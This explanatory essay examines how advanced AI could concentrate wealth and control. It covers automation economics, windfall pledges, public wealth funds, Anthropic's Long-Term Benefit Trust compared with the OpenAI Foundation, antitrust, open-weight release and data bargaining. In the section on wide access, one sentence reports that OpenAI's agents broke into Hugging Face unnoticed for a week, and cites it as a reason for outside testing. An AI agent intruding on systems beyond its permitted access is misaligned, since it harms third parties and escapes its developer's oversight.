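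Many poorer countries grew richer because their workers made goods or answered phones for lower wages than workers elsewhere would accept. Korinek and Stiglitz warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could remove this advantage. A call centre in Manila, for example, might lose its contracts to software owned by a company in California, even if everyone in the Philippines could use the same software.

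### If AI replaces most labour

Economic models of full automation depend above all on how easily capital, which here includes machines and software, can substitute for labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, businesses increase the ratio of capital to labour they use by σ%. In a standard model:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = A × (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

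K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and A is a constant. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so adding capital makes workers scarcer and raises their share of income. When σ is above 1, adding capital raises the owners' share.

Suppose capital receives 40% of income at first, and the amount of capital per worker then rises tenfold.

| Elasticity, σ | Output per worker | Capital's share | Wages |
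|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as high | 6% | 2.4 times as high |
| 1 | 2.5 times as high | 40% | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 3.5 times as high | 68% | 1.9 times as high |
| Perfect substitutes | 4.6 times as high | 87% | Unchanged |

With σ at 2, labour's share falls by almost half, but wages still nearly double, so a falling share doesn't prove that workers are getting poorer. Wages stop rising only when machines can fully replace people. They can fall if the machines also become cheaper, because employers won't keep paying a worker $30 an hour for a job a machine does for $10.

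Most estimates from past data put σ below 1. Those data cannot show whether AI will change σ, because no earlier machine could do most of what people do.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) analyses what happens if machines can fully replace workers. At first, machines and people must share the existing factories and equipment, so wages fall. Wages can recover if investors build enough additional capital. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, people may stay worse off because demand from machines raises its price. The paper also shows that the winners would gain enough to compensate the losers, although a market does not require them to.

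In the past, when the rich accumulated capital, returns on it tended to fall and wages to rise, which limited inequality. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that this would no longer happen if capital could do all the work. A family's wealth would then depend on how much it owned at the start and how much of its income it reinvested. Two families might each start with $1 million, earn a 10% return and have no wages. If one reinvested 80% of its income and the other 20%, they would have about $47 million and $2.7 million after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect the same to happen between countries, since poor ones could no longer catch up by offering cheap labour.

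Critics have questioned nearly every step of this argument. The technology writer Ben Thompson, in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), expects people to keep wanting things from other people, which would keep some human work valuable. Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* (2026) that the scenario assumes humans will control such powerful AI and that today's property rights will survive it. If he is right, forecasts of who will own the shares overlook the larger danger that these assumptions will fail.

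The economist Matthew Rognlie raised an older objection, about depreciation, to Thomas Piketty's work on inequality. An owner whose chips earn $100 but lose $60 in value has an income of only $40, and AI chips go out of date quickly. Large fortunes also break up through spending, gifts, bad investments and division among heirs. Both effects would slow the concentration of wealth, but they would do little for someone who owns nothing and can no longer find paid work.

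The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated a more than 10% chance that inequality and unemployment from AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years, even with practical safeguards. The survey set a low threshold for financial catastrophe, so this is not a forecast of mass unemployment.

### What depends on who is in control

AI would reduce demand for human work whoever owned it. Fifty small developers selling a machine that does a job for $10 an hour would push down the wage for that job as surely as one large developer would, and perhaps faster, because competition would lower the machine's price. Junior programmers who cannot find a first job and countries that depend on cheap labour would also face the same problem under any ownership.

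How this affects people's incomes depends on who owns the machines. Suppose 100 people each earn $60,000 from work and $40,000 from capital. Applying the table's last row keeps wages at $60,000 and raises income from capital to an average of $400,000 a person. Output and wages are the same whoever owns the capital. If everyone owns an equal share, each person receives $460,000. If one person owns everything, that person receives about $40 million and the other 99 receive $60,000 each.

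Control of an AI developer matters when the people who have it can change how the gains are divided, as OpenAI's directors did in the 2025 recapitalisation. OpenAI's reason was that it needed capital, not anything about what AI can do. Whether a developer makes deals with companies its executives partly own also depends on who controls it.

Prices depend on how concentrated control of the industry is. A user who values AI at $98 a month and pays $20 keeps $78 of the benefit. If one developer had no serious rivals and charged $80, the user would keep $18 and the developer would get the other $60. Users have done well so far largely because several developers compete for them and investors have paid for much of the computing.

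## Proposals for spreading control or gains

Some proposals would change who receives an AI developer's profits. Others would change who appoints its directors, or how many developers can compete with it. Most need the consent of people who stand to lose something, and a company gives up future profits or power most easily while it still seems unlikely to gain them.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could not earn without breakthroughs in AI that transformed the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly and go especially towards reducing any harm from the AI behind the profits.

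The promised share can rise with profits, like an income tax. Suppose a company promises 1% of its annual profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. If it earned $2 trillion in a year, it would pay:

(1% × $900 billion) + (20% × $1 trillion) = $209 billion

That is a little over 10% of its profits. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, would owe nothing.

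A company's directors have the most reason to sign such a promise early, when it costs little and might win the trust of governments and staff. If they see a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion, the expected payment is about $2 billion. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected payment is more than $100 billion. By then companies would have little reason to sign, and any that already had would have a strong reason to look for a way out.

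OpenAI's profit caps were a stricter version of a windfall promise, but OpenAI abolished them when it wanted more money from investors. A windfall promise would therefore need an outside beneficiary with the right to sue. Even then, a company could reinvest its profits or move them to an affiliate that had made no such promise, and rivals that had not signed could use the money they kept to compete.

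*Democratising AI* (2023) presents the windfall clause as a middle way, out of concern that taxes might not be enough to share the profits of a monopoly. A tax binds every company in a country, including unwilling ones, but the money normally stays in that country, while a windfall donation could go to people anywhere.

### Public shareholdings

A government can also own part of the companies. A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens and may pay them a dividend, as Alaska has done with its oil money since 1982. In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year to a fund for all adult citizens. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the first year's transfer would be worth about $21 billion, or roughly $80 for each American adult. After ten years, if it sold nothing, the fund would own about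 22% of the company:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22

The United States has taken small steps toward public ownership of company shares. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a plan for a national wealth fund. That August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already awarded. Intel's case suggests that a company might agree to give the public shares when it needs money, land or electricity from the government. A developer that needed none of these would probably resist, and legislators would have to impose a tax.

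Owning shares in AI companies gives a government a reason to regulate them leniently. If it held 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the developer's value by a tenth would cost the government $10 billion. The income could also make rulers less dependent on taxpayers, a danger that Drago and Laine describe in oil states. A legal right to an annual dividend would help if courts could enforce it. Citizens of countries without a frontier developer would still get nothing unless their governments bought shares.

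Anthropic has set up a private fund with some of the same aims. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that in October 2026 the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $75 billion at the $88.91 closing price on 20 November, just after Anthropic's stock market listing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the fund will give to charities and may also directly support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation. Voters have no say in the fund's decisions, and its shares carry no general voting rights at Anthropic.

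### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to keep its directors faithful to its mission without making a charity its parent. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock with no claim on profits. The stock lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, currently four of seven.

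The trust has five seats. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and all trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The four trustees at the listing were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

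The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they may have other reasons to stay on good terms with it, such as the prospect of a job there. One of them, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that this prospect affected his decisions as a trustee, but a rule against hiring trustees for some years after they leave would remove the incentive.

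The seven co-founders control the other three board seats. A company they own holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however many shares Anthropic later sells. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote that share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

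Neither Anthropic's trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop the release of a dangerous model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

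The trust has a board majority only if it fills all four of its seats. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted in early October that one of those seats had been empty since May. This left the board with three directors from the trust and three others, and under the company certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie.

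### Who can overrule the trust?

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's stockholders could abolish the trust. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. loops found no way, in the certificate in force before the listing, for stockholders to do so without the trust's consent. Any such power would have to be in the separate trust agreement, which was still secret. Days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also reported that the trust's terms were undisclosed.

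After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive another special class of stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust protects the mission much better from outside investors than from the people who run the company. He expects the trust to become the main power at Anthropic once enough founders have left.

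| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| How many company directors does it appoint? | All | Four of seven |
| Who chooses its members? | Its own directors | Existing trustees |
| Does it profit from the company? | Yes, it owned 26% in October 2025 | No |
| Do its members sit on the company's board? | Nine of eleven do | They are a separate body |
| Can it halt a model's release? | Yes, through its safety committee | Only through directors it elects |

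The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, but the trustees have fewer reasons to hold back from using theirs. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, said of the OpenAI directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". State attorneys general can also hold the Foundation to its charitable purpose. Anthropic's business never belonged to a charity, so the attorneys general did not have the same grounds to set conditions for its listing.

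Neither body has faced a revolt like the one against OpenAI's board in 2023. Anthropic's suppliers hold non-voting shares, but the company still needs their chips. About $71 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year from September 2026. The listing raised about $117 billion, so Anthropic could afford some delay to a new model. A pause long enough to cut its revenue would be harder to sustain, and the trustees would also need the staff's support.

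Other developers could copy the trust only if their founders and investors agreed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust's stock at the end of an early funding round and the trust's power was to grow in stages. Investors competing to buy into a young company may accept such terms, but shareholders who already elect the whole board of a listed company would have little reason to.

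### Public computing and antitrust

More developers could compete if governments paid for the computing. California's SB 53, for example, set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Universities and start-ups have an obvious reason to support this, and legislators may like it because it offends few people. But at about $38 billion a gigawatt, a government would have to spend more than $70 billion to match the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and the chips would soon need replacing.

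A much smaller cluster would not produce a rival to OpenAI, but it could still support research that companies neglect, including tests of those companies' models. Officials would decide who could use it, and they might favour political allies.

Antitrust enforcers can act without companies' consent. They can ask a court to ban exclusive contracts between developers and cloud companies, block mergers or break up a company. But courts are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. He restricted Google's exclusive contracts, including those for its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

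Breaking up a developer would also require each part to pay for training its own models. Bans on exclusive contracts seem more promising because they preserve the advantages of size and make it easier for newcomers to rent chips. They work best if imposed before competitors have given up.

### Open-weight release

A developer can spread its technology without anyone else's permission by letting people download its model. Companies that trail the leader usually have the strongest commercial reason to do this, because free models attract users and push down the leader's prices. They have less reason to do it if they catch up. A government could make open release a condition of public funding, but the leading developers can raise money elsewhere.

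Releasing AI models openly might not spread power very far, because the best closed models may stay ahead and people may need a lot of capital to profit from an open one (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*). For example, a small charity could download a frontier-sized model for free but be unable to afford the chips to run it for a million people.

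### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues would instead give more power to the people who produce the information that AI companies use, such as journalists, researchers and artists. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Whoever can collect and process the most information then gets most of the value. Vincent and colleagues fear that as AI makes it easier to extract that value, fewer people will be able to earn a living by producing new information.

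Suppose 1,000 news sites each ask an AI company for $1 million a year. The company can turn down any one of them, because the other 999 cover most of the same events. If all 1,000 negotiate through one organisation, a refusal leaves the company with no fresh news. The organisation could bargain over how the company uses the articles and what the company must report, as well as over payment.

This works only if the producers join and stay. Any site could gain by leaving the group and selling its articles cheaply, and AI companies might collect the same facts from other websites or generate their own training data. Competitors who set terms together also risk breaking antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create a legal exemption, or at least clarify what the law already allows. AI companies would have reason to negotiate as long as they needed new human work and could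 not get it any other way.

Success could also strengthen the largest developers. Google could easily pay a $1 billion bill for news, but most start-ups could not. Vincent and colleagues suggest that small companies look for data suited to their own products, but a fee based on revenue would do more to keep newcomers in the market.

### The case for a few careful developers

Spreading the technology itself is more controversial than spreading the profits. One objection is that it takes only one reckless developer to cause a disaster. If each developer has a 2% chance a year of releasing something catastrophic, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

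1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is about 10% with five developers and about 64% with fifty. The real increase would probably be smaller, since most of the additional developers would have weaker models. But inspectors could examine five companies much more thoroughly than fifty.

Rivalry can also make each developer less careful. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said open Chinese models will probably tell users whatever they want. She asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their safeguards as this competition grew (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

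The most serious argument against open release is the risk of misuse. A company that runs its own model can watch for people planning a cyberattack, block them and correct the model. Once people have downloaded an open model, they can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Closed models are only months ahead of open ones, so when a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders have little time to prepare before an open model has it too.

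Fewer projects would also make international agreements easier to check. Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a "trust dilemma" over superintelligence. Each would rather hold back if it can be confident that the others are holding back too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does best by racing whatever the others do. They think inspectors could provide that confidence, because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary civilian AI. They do not want any country to win the race, because the officials in charge of the winning system would gain unprecedented power at home.

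### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access doubt that a small group of developers would stay careful, or that anyone could replace them if they didn't. Within two years of starting OpenAI, some of its founders feared that Musk might become a dictator. A government that licensed five trusted companies in 2026 would be relying on whoever led them in 2036. The government would also have an easy way to control AI, by pressuring the five chief executives.

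If many groups have capable models, a would-be dictator cannot count on being the only one with advanced AI. Opposition parties, courts and smaller countries could use their own models to detect a plot or defend their computers. A customer cut off by one supplier could run another model. If everyone relied on the same one or two models, a single hidden flaw could affect hospitals, banks and armies at once.

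Access also helps outsiders find mistakes. If each research team has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model, the chance that at least one of ten independent teams will find it is 89%. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is a reason not to leave testing to developers alone.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, so wide access to a model that finds such flaws might make everyone safer after a dangerous transition. A released virus has no comparable repair. The answer could therefore differ by ability, and a model whose programming skills are safe to release may still be unsafe because of the biological information it can provide.

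### Few developers, many checks

An intermediate approach is to accept that only a few organisations will build the most dangerous models, and try to stop any of them from acting unchecked. Several research teams can look for flaws in a model without receiving a copy if its developer gives them enough access. Auditors, courts, legislators and employees can each have some power to expose or stop a bad decision. Older or less dangerous models can remain open.

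This seems the best available position for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. It gives up some protection against domination, but a mistake can't be corrected after an open release. For most other models, the benefits of openness are large and the case for restriction is much weaker.

The checks have to be separate in practice. Five auditors provide little protection if the developer pays them all and decides what they see. Developers would have to accept inspection, and legislators would have to require it of those that refused. Both are most likely to act after an accident that is frightening but small enough to recover from. Developers may also accept common rules before then, to stop less careful competitors from gaining an advantage.

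### Altman's June 2026 statement

In June 2026, as OpenAI announced that it had filed for a stock market listing, Altman published a post about the company's future. He argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). OpenAI's founders had made much the same argument in 2015.

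OpenAI has spread the use of AI widely. Most of its users pay nothing, and it released two open-weight models in August 2025. But its strongest models are closed, so it can change their price, the rules for using them, or who has access.

Control of OpenAI is much narrower, since it rests with the Foundation's eleven directors. Under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal group assesses each new model, but Altman or someone he appoints decides whether it is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker reports. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision.

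Altman could reply that competition prevents OpenAI from dominating, whatever its internal structure. That defence is fair as long as customers can choose between several good models, though only a handful of companies make them.
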